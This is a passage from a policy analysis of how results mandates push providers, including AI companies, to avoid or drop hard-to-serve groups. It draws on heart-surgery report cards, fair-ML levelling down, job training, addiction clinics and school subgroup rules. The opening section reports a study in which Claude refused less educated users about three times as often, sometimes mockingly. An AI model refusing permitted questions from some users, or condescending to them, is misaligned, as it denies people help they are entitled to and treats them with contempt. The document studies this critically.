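|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 3.61% | almost 11% |
| GPT-4 | 0.19% | 0.03% |
| Llama 3-8B | 1.95% | 1.83% |

Only Claude refused these users more often, at about three times the control rate. It sometimes refused to answer questions that it answered correctly for other people, on subjects such as nuclear power, anatomy and drugs. About 44% of its refusals to less educated users were condescending or mocking, compared with less than 1% for highly educated users. All three models were less accurate on the misconception questions for less educated users and for non-native speakers.

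Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that training may have discouraged the model from answering people it might misinform. If so, nobody decided to withdraw service from these users, and the provider may not have known it was happening. Users cannot easily find out either, because these refusals look like any others and users don't see the answers other people get. To detect the pattern, a regulator would have to send the same questions under different identities, as the researchers did.

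The models date from 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about the chatbots of late 2026. The set-up was also artificial, because language models wrote many of the biographies, which tend towards caricature, and few people introduce themselves before asking a science question. But assistants that remember earlier conversations now have similar information without users having to introduce themselves.

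A mandate to protect vulnerable users could make this behaviour more common. In the experiment by Kempermann and colleagues, the same advice was less safe for users with debts or chronic illness, which is a reason to answer them differently. Refusing is the easiest way to do that. An extra refusal is justified if the answer would probably have harmed the user, which is very unlikely for a question from a school science exam.

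### Letting quality or support decline

The least visible form of withdrawal is letting the service get worse, which requires no written decision. A provider can move its best engineers off a language, stop updating the tests for it, or answer complaints in it after three weeks instead of one. Users notice the decline but can rarely tell whether others have the same experience. A regulator can detect it only by repeating the same measurement over several years.

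This form of withdrawal lowers the group's score, so it does not help a provider meet a minimum score. It is more likely when the provider only has to report results, or when the penalty is too small to matter.

### Levelling down under fairness rules

Much work on "fair" machine learning has aimed to reduce gaps between groups. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, object that many methods achieve equality by making either every group or the better-served groups worse off.

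A bail example on the Oxford Internet Institute's *Unfair Fairness* page shows how this happens. An algorithm wrongly rates many low-risk Black defendants as likely to reoffend. Its developers first change the least certain of these ratings from high risk to low, which helps Black defendants but also means that more high-risk defendants are wrongly rated low risk. At some point the developers will accept no more of those mistakes. If a gap between Black and white defendants remains, they can close it only by changing some white defendants' ratings from low risk to high. Those white defendants may then be jailed until trial, without any benefit to Black defendants.

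Mittelstadt and colleagues instead propose minimum rates for every group, such as the share of cancers that a screening tool must find. This removes the incentive to harm the better-served group, but a provider can still withdraw service from the worse-served one.

A gap rule does not inevitably lead to levelling down. Earlier studies found levelling down in systems that handle images and language, but *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a different result in systems that use tables of data, such as those that predict income or credit risk. It tested eight methods of reducing bias on 44 tasks. Depending on the method, the rate of favourable decisions rose strongly for disadvantaged groups in 37.5% to 84.4% of tasks and fell strongly for advantaged groups in 31.3% to 62.5%. The methods mostly moved benefits from one group to the other. When the best method was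 applied only to disadvantaged groups, they still gained and the others lost nothing, although using different procedures for different groups may raise legal problems.

Whether a gap rule helps anyone can also depend on what the provider gives up by complying. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) includes a simulation of a platform that chooses whether to show people a valuable advertisement, such as one for a job. The following example uses the simulation's formulas, with amounts in dollars.

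The platform earns $0.20 if someone clicks on the job ad. Showing a man a different ad earns it $0.03, so it shows the job ad only to the roughly 90 in 1,000 men whose chance of clicking is above 15%. Women are just as likely to click, but other advertisers compete to reach them, and showing a woman a different ad earns $0.40. Even a certain click on the job ad would earn less, so no woman sees it.

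Suppose a rule now requires the platform to show the job ad to equal shares of men and women. Showing it to one man and one woman earns at most $0.40 and gives up $0.43, so the platform stops showing it to anybody. The 90 men lose the ad and the women gain nothing. If the rule also holds the number of impressions (times the ad appears) at 90, the platform must show it to 45 men and 45 women. Women then gain, men lose less than under the first rule, and the platform earns less.

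The result depends on strong competition for women's attention. If showing a woman a different ad earned $0.20, the equal-shares rule alone would result in about 27 women in 1,000 seeing the job ad, but the number of men who see it would still fall from 90 to 27.

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found signs of the same effect on a real platform. In a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice over housing advertisements, Meta agreed to bring the race and gender mix of an ad's audience closer to that of the people eligible to see it. The researchers ran 36 pairs of identical ads, applying Meta's correction system to one ad in each pair. In all 18 tests of race, the racial mix was off by more than 10% without the system and by less than 10% with it. But the corrected ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average,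 and each person reached cost the advertiser 12% more.

A hair-product ad that would normally go mainly to Black women reached fewer people in both groups in four of six comparisons. Six comparisons with $20 ads are weak evidence, and the two ads in each pair went to different audiences, so the average over all 36 pairs deserves more weight. The loss was also avoidable, because a simpler method that divides the advertiser's budget between the groups reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost.

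Meta also applies its system voluntarily to job and credit ads. When the researchers labelled the hair-product ad as a job or credit ad, the racial mix stayed more than 10% off, about as far as without any correction. So the legal duty for housing ads seems to have made a difference, although Meta's way of meeting it reduced the number of people reached.

The settlement also leaves room for selection because it counts ads rather than people. Among ads with at least 1,000 impressions, 19% may miss the 10% target for race. Imana and colleagues calculated from a sample of about 33,000 political ads on Meta's platforms that if a platform exempted the largest 19% of ads, those ads would account for 79% of all impressions. They do not show that Meta does this, but an auditor who checked only the share of compliant ads would not notice if it did. They recommend separate targets for small and large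 advertisers.

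## Published report cards and the selection of heart patients

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began to publish the death rates of named hospitals and surgeons for coronary artery bypass surgery, which routes blood around a blocked heart artery. These published results, called *report cards*, set no minimum standard and imposed no fines, so the two states' experience shows whether publicity alone can make providers selective about whom they serve.

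New York released hospital figures in December 1990 and added figures for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania published both in November 1992. Both states adjusted the figures for patients' risk. In the usual calculation, a statistical model uses age and recorded illnesses to predict each patient's chance of dying. Analysts then divide a surgeon's actual deaths by the predicted deaths and multiply the result by the state's average death rate.

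Suppose the state average is 2%. If a surgeon operates on 100 patients and two die, as the model predicted, the surgeon's published rate is 2%. A colleague who operates on 100 much sicker patients and loses four, also as predicted, gets the same 2%. If the adjustment worked perfectly, accepting sick patients would not, on average, hurt a surgeon's rating.

### Why surgeons might still avoid sick patients

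*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) gives three reasons why report cards can still lead doctors and hospitals to avoid such patients.

Doctors can see risks that are not included in the model. A database may record that a patient has diabetes, while the surgeon can see how far the disease has advanced. Suppose the first surgeon in the example takes ten more patients who each have a 10% chance of dying, but for whom the model predicts only 5%. On average, the surgeon will have three deaths against 2.5 predicted, and the published rate will rise from 2% to 2.4% although the quality of the surgery has not changed.

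Weak surgeons also look better when they take only easy cases. Suppose a good surgeon loses 1% of easy patients and 5% of hard ones, while a weak surgeon loses 1.5% and 12%. If each performs 200 operations, half of them hard, the good surgeon will have about six deaths and the weak one 13 or 14. If both take only easy patients, the expected numbers are two and three, which are too close to tell the surgeons apart. Even perfect risk adjustment would not solve this, because the weak surgeon is worse with hard cases and gains by avoiding them.

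Finally, a patient's death can hurt a surgeon more than a survival helps. Suppose the first surgeon accepts one more patient, whose 10% risk of death the model predicts correctly. If the patient survives, the surgeon's published rate falls from 2% to 1.9%. If the patient dies, it rises to 2.9%. The average effect on the rate is zero, but a rise that puts the surgeon at the bottom of the rankings and in the newspapers may do far more harm than a slight improvement can offset. With an easy patient, whose risk is 1%, a similar rise is only a tenth as likely.

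### Finding patients whom surgeons could not select

Dranove and colleagues tested for selection using records from 1987 to 1994 from Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people. The records covered the vast majority of elderly beneficiaries who entered hospital with a new heart attack (about 1.8 million patients) or for a bypass (nearly a million).

They measured how sick patients were by how much hospitals had received for treating them in the previous year. They used a *difference-in-differences* design, which compares the change in states that adopted a policy with the change elsewhere over the same period. This removes fixed differences between states as well as national trends, such as the spread of bypass surgery to healthier patients.

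The simple averages already show a difference:

| Average hospital spending in the previous year | 1990 | 1994 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass patients, New York and Pennsylvania | $4,850 | $4,511 | −7.0% |
| Bypass patients, all other states | $3,657 | $3,660 | +0.1% |
| Heart-attack patients, New York and Pennsylvania | $3,110 | $3,373 | +8.5% |
| Heart-attack patients, all other states | $2,660 | $2,910 | +9.4% |

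Bypass patients in the two report-card states became healthier compared with those elsewhere, while heart-attack patients followed nearly the same trend everywhere.

The heart-attack patients matter because surgeons could not choose them. Most bypasses are planned, so a surgeon can decline one. A heart attack is an emergency, and the patient almost always stays in the hospital that first receives them. About 16% of elderly heart-attack patients had a bypass within a year in 1994, so many were candidates for the operation. By following all of them, the researchers could also see what happened to the patients surgeons turned away. They checked whether the report cards had changed the number of heart attacks recorded among older people and found practically no effect.

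For an outcome such as having a bypass within a year, their model can be written as:

Outcome = A + B + g·Z + p·L + q·w + r·L·w + e

Here A is the usual level in the patient's state, B is the national level in that year, and Z stands for traits such as age and sex. L is 1 if a report card was in force and 0 otherwise. Similarly, w is 1 for sicker patients, meaning those who had been in hospital during the year before their heart attack, q is the usual difference between them and other patients, and e is the remaining variation. The report card's effect is therefore p for healthier patients and p + r for sicker ones.

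### Healthier patients gained operations and sicker patients did worse

With controls for hospital characteristics, bypass patients' illness severity fell by 3.7% to 5.3% relative to other states. The range covers two measures of severity (earlier hospital spending and earlier days in hospital) and two assumptions about when New York's report card began to have an effect. Severity among heart-attack patients did not fall.

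The report cards did not reduce the total number of operations. The share of heart-attack patients who had a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 or 0.9 percentage points, depending on the assumed date, from a base of 13.1%. The whole increase went to healthier patients. Sicker patients were about as likely to have a bypass as before, but their rate of angioplasty, in which a doctor widens the artery with a small balloon, fell by 1.5 to 1.7 points from a base of 8.8%. Patients were also less likely to have any of these treatments within a day of arriving.

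Health outcomes worsened mainly for sicker patients. Report cards raised their rate of readmission for heart failure by about 2.1 percentage points, while lowering the rate for healthier patients by 0.2 points. The increase is large compared with the 9.4% of all heart-attack patients who returned with heart failure in 1994. Repeat heart attacks among sicker patients also rose by about 0.4 points.

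The evidence on deaths is weaker. Mortality within a year rose by an average of about 0.45 percentage points from a base of 33%, but the increase was only marginally significant. Among sicker patients, mortality rose by 0.8 points when the researchers assumed that the report cards took effect in both states in 1993. When they used the earlier date for New York, they found no significant increase. Hospital spending rose by about 4% on average. Dranove and colleagues conclude from the higher spending and worse outcomes that the report cards reduced welfare, at least in the short run.

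Lost procedures alone cannot easily explain the size of the harm. Angioplasties fell by about 1.6 points while heart-failure readmissions rose by 2.1 points, which is more than one extra readmission for each procedure lost. Dranove and colleagues consider the figure plausible because patients were also treated later and hospitals probably changed other practices that the records do not show. But this explanation attributes much of the harm to unmeasured changes, which makes it less certain that the report cards caused it.

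Several checks support the finding on selection. When the researchers compared New York and Pennsylvania only with Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey, bypass rates rose by nearly one point for healthier patients and fell by nearly one point for sicker ones. Heart-failure readmissions among sicker patients still increased. These effects also remained after allowing for an existing trend in the two states. But only two states adopted this kind of report card, so other changes in their hospitals during those years could have produced a similar pattern, and the usual statistical tests can overstate the certainty of the results.

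The same study also found some evidence that report cards improved the matching of patients to hospitals. If sick patients benefit most from a skilled hospital, published results should help them find one. In the report-card states, heart-attack patients within each hospital became more alike, which suggests that patients of different severity were going to different hospitals. Teaching hospitals there, which train doctors and which the researchers treat as probably better, received sicker heart-attack patients than before. Among bypass patients, average severity stayed about the same at teaching hospitals but fell by more than 10% at the others. Some patients whom one hospital avoided may therefore have reached a better one. By the researchers' estimates, this benefit did not make up for the harm to sicker patients as a whole.

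### What doctors reported, and the effect on racial gaps

Doctors' own accounts also point to selection. According to Dranove and colleagues' summary of a 1996 survey by Schneider and Epstein, 63% of cardiac surgeons said the report cards led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery. Other economists describe the answers more mildly, saying surgeons became less willing to operate on severe cases. Among cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, 59% said it had become harder to find surgeons for severely ill candidates.

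Surgeons who disliked the report cards had a reason to exaggerate the damage, so their survey answers alone would be weak evidence of how many patients missed out on surgery. The cardiologists' answers are more persuasive because the report cards did not rate cardiologists. Those answers also fit the Medicare records, although the measured fall of 4% to 5% in average severity is much smaller than 63% of surgeons taking only healthier patients would suggest.

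Surgeons who try to avoid high-risk patients may use race as a crude sign of risk. *Racial profiling* (Werner, Asch and Polsky, 2005) compared the treatment of white heart-attack patients with that of Black and Hispanic patients before and after New York released its first bypass report card. The gap in bypass use widened in New York immediately after the release but did not change significantly in the comparison states. The gaps in angioplasty and in cardiac catheterisation, a procedure often used to examine the arteries, changed no more in New York than elsewhere, so the report card is a more likely cause than a general worsening of care for minority patients.

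New York's report card did not mention race, so a mandate can reduce access for a subgroup that its drafters never considered. The gap later returned to roughly its earlier level, but Werner and colleagues' results do not establish why. Surgeons may have learned that the adjustment was fairer to them than they had feared, or the initial publicity may have faded.

Published ratings could also help minority patients. The Commonwealth Fund's *Quality Report Cards, Selection of Cardiac Surgeons, and Racial Disparities* (2005) summarises research by Mukamel and colleagues in which patients with little education, particularly Black patients, had 12% to 30% higher odds than others of having a lower-quality surgeon. These patients would gain the most if their doctors used the ratings to refer them to better surgeons. But in a survey the summary cites, only 38% of New York cardiologists said that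 the reports affected their referrals.

### The case that report cards saved lives

Early studies of New York were far more favourable. Hannan and colleagues reported in 1994 that the state's risk-adjusted death rate after bypass surgery fell by 41% between 1989 and 1992. A risk-adjusted rate can fall because surgeons improve or because hospitals record their patients' other illnesses more thoroughly, which raises the number of predicted deaths.

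Peterson, DeLong and colleagues (1998) avoided that problem in *The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling* by also looking at unadjusted deaths. Among elderly Medicare patients, deaths within 30 days of a bypass fell by 33% in New York between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19% nationwide. By 1992 New York had the lowest risk-adjusted death rate of any state.

Peterson and colleagues also checked whether patients were losing access to bypass surgery. If New York's surgeons had been refusing many people, more residents would be expected to go to other states for the operation, but the share who did so fell from 12.5% to 11.3%. Elderly heart-attack patients in New York became more likely to have a bypass, and the recorded risk of those who had one increased.

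These figures are good evidence against a general reduction in surgery, but they don't rule out selection. Dranove and colleagues also found more bypasses among heart-attack patients, but all the extra operations went to the healthier ones. Similarly, the total share of patients leaving the state can fall while more of the sickest leave. Omoigui and colleagues found in 1996 that a larger percentage of high-risk bypass patients transferred out of New York after the report cards began.

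The rise in recorded risk is harder to reconcile with Dranove and colleagues' results. The two teams used different measures and periods, and Dranove and colleagues compared New York and Pennsylvania with other states, while the other team followed New York alone. These differences may explain the contradiction, but neither study proves it.

Results from Massachusetts raise a different doubt about the favourable studies. Ghali, Ash and colleagues (1997), in *Statewide quality improvement initiatives and mortality after cardiac surgery*, studied 12 Massachusetts hospitals, all those that performed heart surgery except one for veterans. The state had no public report card, yet its risk-adjusted death rate after bypass surgery fell by 42% between 1990 and 1994, about as much as New York's had. Heart surgery was getting safer in many places, so most of New York's improvement might have happened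 without report cards. New York's lead over the national average in Peterson and colleagues' figures is better evidence for the report cards than the total fall in its death rate. However, Ghali and colleagues describe the unadjusted Medicare trends as generally similar across the states they compared and the country as a whole.

### How the death rate can fall while more people die

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies counted different patients. A study of people who had surgery leaves out anyone surgeons turned away. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a state has 150 healthier and 100 sicker heart patients, and surgeons have time for 200 operations. Healthier patients have a 2% chance of dying with or without surgery. Sicker patients have a 10% chance with surgery and a 20% chance without it. After a report card appears, surgeons replace 50 sicker patients with 50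 healthier ones.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Healthier patients who have surgery | 100 | 150 |
| Sicker patients who have surgery | 100 | 50 |
| Deaths among surgery patients | 12 of 200 (6%) | 8 of 200 (4%) |
| Deaths among all 250 patients | 13 | 18 |

The death rate after surgery falls by a third, to 4%, but five more people die overall. Good risk adjustment would correct that rate for the healthier mix of surgical patients, but only as far as the records showed how sick they were. It would still leave out the deaths of people who never had the operation.

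Dranove and colleagues showed that this can account for the favourable results. When they applied their method only to people who had a bypass, the report cards appeared to reduce mortality within a year by about one percentage point, close to the 0.7-point improvement in 30-day mortality that Peterson and colleagues had estimated. The harm to sicker patients appeared only when they counted everyone with a heart attack.

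Selection can also help patients. If surgeons had been operating on people too frail to benefit, refusing some of them would save lives, and the last row of the table would improve. A study of everyone at risk can detect either harm or benefit, so it is better evidence than a study of surgery patients alone.

It also matters which patients a report card counts. California and Wisconsin published death rates by illness instead of by operation, so a hospital could not improve its figures just by declining to operate. Dranove and colleagues found no robust sign of selection there, and heart-failure readmissions fell by 0.6 points relative to states without report cards. They had expected little effect from these programmes, whose data were less detailed, so the comparison is only suggestive. New York later excluded some exceptionally risky cases from its published rates, another way to reduce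 the penalty for accepting them.

### Surgeons' own motivation and the longer run

If surgeons respond to ratings only because patients shop around, the report cards should have had little effect. The Commonwealth Fund's *Patients may be making fatal mistake ignoring bypass ratings* describes a study by Jha and Epstein of 31 New York hospitals between 1989 and 2002. Patients could greatly reduce their chance of dying by choosing a top-rated provider, but Jha and Epstein saw no real evidence that they did. Cardiologists seldom chose one for them either. A 1996 survey in New York had found that the report cards had little effect on referrals, according to Brown, Epstein and Schneider (2013) in *Influence of cardiac surgeon report cards on patient referral by cardiologists*.

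Kolstad (2013), in *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic*, offers another explanation for improvement: surgeons may simply want to be good at their work, and they learn from report cards for the first time how they compare with their colleagues. Kolstad used Pennsylvania's report cards to separate the effect of what surgeons learned about their own performance from the effect of the ratings on demand for their services. Surgeons responded four times as strongly to the new information as to profit. If that is right, report cards can improve care even if patients don't read them.

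Showing the results privately to the surgeons might then be enough. A US health agency's summary, *Publicly reporting quality information may inadvertently reduce, rather than improve, care quality*, suggests this because private ratings would give doctors less reason to avoid risky patients. Evidence from Pennsylvania casts doubt on the idea. *Do Health Care Report Cards Cause Providers to Select Patients* (Chen and Meinecke, 2012) studied the early 1990s, when surgeons there were already treating the patients on whom the state would later rate them but the public could not yet see any ratings. The Healthcare Economist blog post *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012) concludes from this study and work by Dranove and colleagues that report cards affect both quality and selection only once the public has them.

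The two Pennsylvania results may be compatible. Before the first release, surgeons knew they would be rated but not how they compared with their peers, so they lacked the information that, in Kolstad's account, drives improvement. A fair test of private ratings would give surgeons their comparative results and withhold them from everyone else.

Over a longer period, report cards can also change which surgeons and hospitals perform bypass surgery. Dranove and colleagues could observe at most the first four years, and they note that later benefits might be large as some surgeons stop performing bypasses and others improve their skills. Jha and Epstein found that surgeons with poor results were more likely to leave practice. *The Role of Information in Medical Markets*, which uses New York data for 1991 to 1999, found that hospitals identified as poor performers lost relatively healthy patients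 to competitors and later improved. So patients, or someone acting for them, responded to some extent. These studies support the view that report cards can raise quality in time, but they do not track patients who never had surgery.

Reviews of the wider literature are cautiously positive about results but raise concerns about access. *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes* (Kelham, Wragg and Jones, 2019) reports that earlier reviews found mostly favourable effects and possibly lower mortality, but that the studies differ too much for a firm conclusion. One such review, *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*, includes a study of Cleveland, where a local programme rated hospitals and deaths fell at a rate statistically indistinguishable from that in the rest of the state. A review that combines average death rates may also miss harm that falls mainly on the sickest patients.

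Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026), in *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, likewise find modest improvements in some outcomes and signs that surgeons avoid high-risk cases. They chose studies partly by their own judgement and did not formally assess the risk of bias, so their review is better evidence of what the field believes than of how large the effects are. After more than three decades, researchers still disagree about whether heart-surgery report cards do more good than harm, though they disagree less about whether publishing results tempts surgeons to avoid risky patients.

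### From surgeons to AI providers

All three of Dranove and colleagues' reasons can apply to an AI service. A chatbot company sees its users' conversations, so it knows far more about who is at risk than a regulator with a table of ages and languages. It could refuse the riskiest people within an age group, and adjusting for age would not reveal this. A company whose product is weak in some language could answer only simple questions in that language and look nearly as good as a better competitor. Bad luck hardly affects a chatbot's true average, because it answers millions of questions, while a surgeon's annual rate may depend on a hundred operations. But regulators may test only a few hundred cases, and a single death reported in the newspapers can damage a company however good its average is.

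The surgeons' behaviour also weakens the argument that a duty to report results gives providers no reason to exclude anyone. New York and Pennsylvania set no minimum standard for results, yet surgeons still seem to have become more selective about which patients they treated. An AI company that must publish how often its product fails children might likewise restrict children's use to avoid publishing poor results.

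A surgeon, however, refuses one patient at a time, usually after learning about that patient's condition, whereas an AI provider can exclude a whole group by policy at almost no cost per person. A surgeon who already performs bypasses also needs no large new investment to accept a sick patient, so selection shifts the mix of patients by a few per cent. An AI company that faces a high fixed cost to serve a group has reason to serve either all of it or none. The heart studies therefore provide little evidence about how often companies will close a service to a whole group. They are better evidence about selective refusals of the requests most likely to worsen a company's results.

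Unlike a company that blocks a group, a surgeon can decline patients without the public seeing it. Researchers could detect the pattern only because Medicare held records on nearly every older American who reached hospital with a heart attack. AI regulators have no such records, and a provider's data cover only the people it serves. A regulator would therefore need surveys of all teenagers, or of all speakers of a language, to learn who had lost the service and what they used instead. To measure accuracy alone, outsiders can choose the test cases themselves, as the published audits of facial analysis did, so a company cannot improve its score by choosing easy users.

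Sick heart patients who were turned away in New York and Pennsylvania could sometimes go to a teaching hospital better equipped to treat them, but a teenager excluded from one chatbot may find only another with weaker safeguards.

Kolstad's finding about motivation is the hardest to apply to AI companies. A surgeon who must improve after a bad rating also decides whether to accept the next patient. In an AI company, the engineers who would be embarrassed by poor results for children may have no say in whether the company keeps serving children. But one surgeon's improvement helps only that surgeon's patients, while a company that fixes its model can give every user the better version in its next update.

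## Pay and penalties tied to results in job training, clinics and schools

Financial incentives can make an organisation selective about whom it serves, even if nobody publishes its results. Suppose a job-training centre has 100 places and receives a bonus if at least 68% of its trainees find work. The invented figures below compare applicants who finished high school with those who dropped out.

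| | Find work after the course | Would have found work anyway | Extra jobs per 100 places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 75% | 70% | 5 |
| Dropouts | 55% | 40% | 15 |

The centre gets the bonus if it takes only graduates and misses the target if it takes more than 35 dropouts. But dropouts gain three times as much from the course, because most of the graduates would have found work without it. The bonus therefore pays the centre to turn away the people it could help most. With other figures, the graduates might gain more than the dropouts, and favouring graduates would do some good.

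### Placement targets in job training

The Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 set up the main US training programme for disadvantaged workers, with more than 600 local centres. Funding covered only a small fraction of the people who qualified, so the centres had to choose whom to train. The Act required them to train people who could benefit from training and who most needed it, though these could be different people.

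Part of a centre's budget depended on its results, as Heckman, Heinrich and Smith describe in *The Performance of Performance Standards* (2002). The federal government set targets for trainees' employment rate and wages, measured either when they left the programme or 13 weeks later. It also supplied a formula for adjusting the targets to the local economy and the mix of trainees, a form of risk adjustment. A successful centre could receive 20% to 30% on top of its regular budget, and one that fell far short could face a sanction. Centres could spend the award on later trainees but not on staff bonuses.

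Critics said that centres achieved their high placement rates by "creaming", or selecting the people who are easiest to place. Anderson, Burkhauser and Raymond (1993), in *The Effect of Creaming on Placement Rates*, estimated how much this affected placement rates in Tennessee. They compared the state's trainees with a survey sample of people who qualified for the programme, to estimate how traits such as education affected the chances of getting in and of finding a job afterwards.

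The centres did engage in creaming, choosing applicants who were more likely to find jobs and mainly passing over people with little education or poor health. But if they had picked trainees at random from everyone who qualified, about 62% would have found jobs, compared with the 71% who did. Training only high-school dropouts would have cut the success rate by nearly a quarter.

The nine-point difference is uncertain. *Reality or Illusion* (1992), an earlier version of the study, estimated a fall of 12.7 points, from 69.4% to 56.7%. More than a third of that fall came from the small share of trainees who lived in cities, and that share depended more on the number of training places in each area than on whom the local centres chose. The centres also did not avoid every group that was hard to find jobs for. Mothers on welfare were among the least likely to find a job after training, but they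 were more likely than others to get a training place.

### Selection by staff and decisions by applicants

Researchers who compare trainees with everyone who qualifies can mistake people's own decisions for selection by staff. Heckman and colleagues therefore separate the steps into the programme: qualifying, hearing about it, applying, being accepted and enrolling. Many people who qualified already had steady, low-paid jobs and seldom took part. They earned more than most others who qualified, so their absence made the trainees look more disadvantaged and could hide creaming, where staff pick the applicants most likely to do well.

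In a study that Heckman and colleagues summarise, Heckman and Smith examined the steps from hearing about the programme to enrolling in it at four centres. Adults with fewer than ten years of schooling were scarce in the programme partly because many had never heard of it, which staff could do little about. But those who had heard of it were also less likely to apply and be accepted, and those accepted were less likely to enrol.

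Staff had the most influence at the enrolment step, where Black applicants, people without a high-school diploma, people from poorer families and people who had not worked recently were less likely to get through. This is better evidence of creaming than the Tennessee figures, although some of these applicants may have found a job or lost interest before enrolling.

Heckman, Smith and Taber predicted what each applicant to a centre in Corpus Christi, Texas, would earn after the programme. They found that caseworkers there instead preferred applicants with low predicted earnings, although this made the targets harder to meet, and they attribute this to the caseworkers' wish to help the neediest. Evidence from one centre out of more than 600 cannot show that creaming was rare, but it does show that staff can resist an incentive, perhaps more easily when they do not personally receive the award.

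The centre in Cook County, which includes Chicago, passed the incentive on to its contractors. It gave them much stricter targets than the state had given the centre, and it chose contractors mainly by whether they had met earlier targets for cost per job placement. An AI company probably resembles Cook County more than Corpus Christi, because its managers can tie pay to a target and its staff rarely decide case by case whom to help.

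### Targets that did not measure the benefit

An experiment at 16 of the centres can show whether creaming wasted money. The centres randomly chose which accepted applicants could enter the programme and which had to wait at least 18 months. The difference between the two groups' later earnings measures the effect of access to the programme.

Heckman and colleagues used the experiment to estimate how much people at different earnings levels gained. Among women, the gain was roughly the same from the 20th percentile of earnings to the 90th. It was zero for the lowest fifth, who earned nothing with or without the programme. The estimate assumes that training does not change how people rank by earnings.

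They conclude that creaming caused only small gains or losses in efficiency, so an objection to it has to rest on fairness. But their samples were too small to rule out large differences between some groups.

The targets themselves were a bigger problem. Heckman and colleagues sorted the applicants into 43 overlapping groups by traits such as race, age and education. They compared each group's short-term results, of the kind the targets used, with its gain from training over 18 and 30 months. The two were only weakly related, and in many comparisons the groups with better short-term results gained less. One possible reason is that good training encourages people to go back to school, which lowers their earnings at first.

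A later book chapter by Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011) came to the same conclusion about the targets and found that creaming might have made the programme slightly more efficient. Barnow and Smith's (2004) review, *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs*, was more critical, finding that most of the evidence showed such targets had led to creaming and had not increased the benefit of training.

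An AI mandate that relied on a convenient measure could go wrong in the same way. For example, if a regulator counted how often a chatbot gives distressed teenagers a helpline number, a company could raise that count without making anyone safer.

### Contracts for addiction treatment in Maine

In the early 1990s, Maine tied its contracts with publicly funded addiction clinics to their results. The state reviewed each organisation's figures once a year and could offer it better or worse contract terms. Shen (2003) tested whether the clinics responded by taking clients who were easier to treat.

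The state's Office of Substance Abuse paid for some of the clinics' outpatients, and Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, paid for others. The new contracts covered the office's funding, so Shen used the Medicaid clients as a comparison group. In records for the fiscal years 1991 to 1995, the share of the office's clients with the most severe problems fell by 7% after the contracts changed, while the share among Medicaid clients rose by 2%. The effect remained after Shen controlled for other factors.

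Some severe cases may have moved from outpatient clinics to more intensive programmes that suited them better. Lu, Ma and Yuan (2003), in *Risk selection and matching in performance-based contracting*, also used data from Maine and found that the contracts led to more referrals and a better match between the severity of illness and the intensity of treatment. Their estimate of "dumping", or getting rid of unprofitable clients, was positive but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Shen's comparison covered only outpatient clinics, so it cannot show how many people found other treatment.

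*Association of Alternative Payment and Delivery Models With Outcomes for Mental Health* (Carlo, Benson and colleagues, 2020), a review of 17 payment schemes, also cites two evaluations that found Maine's first contracts led to more falsified results, so the reported improvements in clients' health are uncertain too.

Maine later introduced a contract that combined a basic payment with bonuses and penalties. *Incentives in a public addiction treatment system* (Stewart, Reif and colleagues, 2018) compared programmes with and without these incentives, before and after the change, using records of 38,932 clients. Clients' problems became more severe in both groups, with no significant difference between them, so the incentives do not seem to have made programmes turn hard cases away.

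But the incentives also failed to shorten waiting times, which was their purpose. *Drug treatment service procurement* (2023), a review of how governments buy such treatment, similarly reports that financial incentives did not cause selection and had little or no effect on whether clients stayed in treatment. An incentive too weak to change waiting times may also be too weak to cause selection, so these results are poor evidence that a strong incentive would be safe.

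Delaware's experience is more encouraging. From 2002 the state paid outpatient addiction programmes partly for filling their capacity and partly for keeping clients until they finished treatment. Carlo and colleagues report that waits became shorter and clients stayed in treatment longer, even though clients seemed to be getting sicker. Programmes may not have moved towards easier clients because turning people away would have lost them money. Researchers had looked for selection or falsified results in only eight of the 17 schemes in the review, so both may be more common than the literature suggests.

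### The subgroup rule in American schools

The closest precedent for a subgroup-specific AI mandate is No Child Left Behind, a US federal law of 2001. It required states to test pupils in reading and mathematics and to set a minimum share who had to be proficient. A school had to reach this share among all its pupils and within each racial group, as well as among pupils from poor families, pupils with disabilities and pupils learning English. States could leave out groups too small to give reliable figures. A school that missed the target for even one group failed for the year.

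The consequences increased with each year of failure, as Kane and Staiger explain in *Racial Subgroup Rules in School Accountability Systems* (2002). After two years, pupils could move to another school in the district. After three, the school had to offer low-income pupils extra help such as tutoring. After five, the district had to replace most of the staff, hand the school to a private operator or turn it into a charter school, which is publicly funded but independently run. The minimum share was also due to rise in steps to 100% after 12 years.

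### Why diverse schools failed more often

Every additional group gave a school another chance to fail. If each group has a 90% chance of meeting the target, independently of the others, a school with one group passes 90% of the time, while a school with five passes only 59% of the time (0.9⁵), even though each group is just as likely to meet the target.

Kane and Staiger found nearly this pattern in California, which already had its own subgroup rule. The state gave money to schools if their overall scores and those of each sizeable group improved enough. Among schools with white, Black and Latino groups, 83% met the target for white pupils, 87% for Black pupils and 90% for Latino pupils. If the results had been independent, 65% of the schools would have met all three targets; 69% did.

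Luck mattered so much because the average score of a few dozen children changes a lot from year to year. Kane and Staiger had earlier estimated that 50% to 80% of the variation in annual changes came from temporary causes, such as a bad flu season or which children happened to be in a class.

Among the smallest fifth of California's elementary schools, 82% of those with one group won an award, compared with 47% of those with four or more. The diverse schools had improved slightly more on average. Kane and Staiger calculated that the rule cost Black and Latino children's schools more than $6 million a year, because those children mostly attended schools with several groups.

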